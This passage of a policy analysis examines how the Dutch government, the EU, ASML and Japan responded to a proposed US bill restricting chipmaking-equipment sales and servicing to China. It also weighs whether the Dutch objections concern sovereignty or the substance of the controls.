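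The cabinet was also taking its case to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. In early December Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally. The Commission has a more direct interest than it would have had two years earlier, because the EU list has covered ASML's best immersion scanners since November 2025. A US rule on those machines would therefore override a European control as well as a Dutch one.

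### ASML and Japan

ASML declined to comment when Reuters asked about the bill in April. By October it was calling US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive, according to the *Global Times*. ASML was presumably making the familiar argument that a ban would create customers for Chinese toolmakers.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. ASML was expecting roughly €9 billion from China in 2026, so losing that much would mean losing most of its Chinese business. Dassen's warning about a full servicing ban implies a somewhat smaller loss, about €6.5 billion based on the company's forecast for the year.

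These losses are large, but ASML could bear them more easily than in 2024 because China now accounts for a much smaller share of its sales. The Dutch government has become more outspoken even as ASML has become less dependent on China, which suggests that the government's resistance doesn't simply rise and fall with the company's Chinese revenue.

Japan has as much reason to object. IO+ notes that Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could all lose sales. The ban on supplying advanced fabs would also hit etching and deposition tools that Japan's own export controls do not cover. Yet the Japanese government does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill.

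Japan's silence does not mean it consents. In 2024 it objected privately to curbs on CXMT, and this became public only because American officials talked about it. In 2026 Japan was also in a serious dispute with China over Taiwan, a bad time to quarrel openly with Washington. Japan also benefits from Dutch lobbying without having to lobby itself, since any change that Sjoerdsma wins for ASML would probably help Tokyo Electron too.

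### Were they objecting to the controls or to the compulsion?

The Dutch reaction was not a retreat from existing controls. None of these statements proposes removing a tool from the Dutch list or approving more licences, and in July Sjoerdsma had called the current controls robust. More tellingly, the government is not known to have threatened to loosen anything if Congress passed the bill, even though it was angry, was losing the argument in Washington, and had valuable cooperation it could have threatened to withdraw.

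The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, during the dispute. The Dutch government was evidently willing to work with Washington when it had a choice.

Dutch ministers say the dispute is about this choice. The bill gives them a good case, since American officials would decide which Dutch machines a Chinese fab may receive and whether a Dutch engineer may repair them. Some Americans who favour tighter controls also prefer persuasion. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep the equipment from China.

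But sovereignty does not fully explain the objections. The Netherlands could have limited servicing on its own authority throughout 2025, when no American law threatened it, but did not. Sjoerdsma's complaint that the restrictions go far too far is also about their content. He would presumably dislike a ban on all immersion scanners even if The Hague had proposed it. The sovereignty argument appears sincere, but it is also convenient because it lets a minister refuse without defending the maintenance of machines at SMIC.

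The bill also helps test the most charitable explanation of the 2025 stall, that the Dutch were saving their concessions for a deal with the new administration. If they were, they had good reason to offer a concession by the autumn of 2026, because a limited servicing rule might have persuaded some members of Congress to drop or delay the bill. There is no public sign of such an offer, which suggests that the Dutch were reluctant to make concessions as well as waiting for a deal. This evidence is only moderately strong. The two governments negotiate in private, and by 2026 the Netherlands had a different government and new grievances against Washington, including the threats over Greenland and the sale of H200 chips to China.

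Pressure on the allies may still work. For the first eight months the deadline was only a proposal, and the White House had not endorsed it. Once the law is in force, sovereignty will become a reason for the Netherlands to adopt matching rules, because otherwise the Commerce Department will control ASML's sales. Under matching rules, Dutch officials can keep handling the licences, though with much less freedom to approve them. The Dutch made a similar choice in September 2024, when they extended their own licensing to two scanner models that Washington had already restricted.
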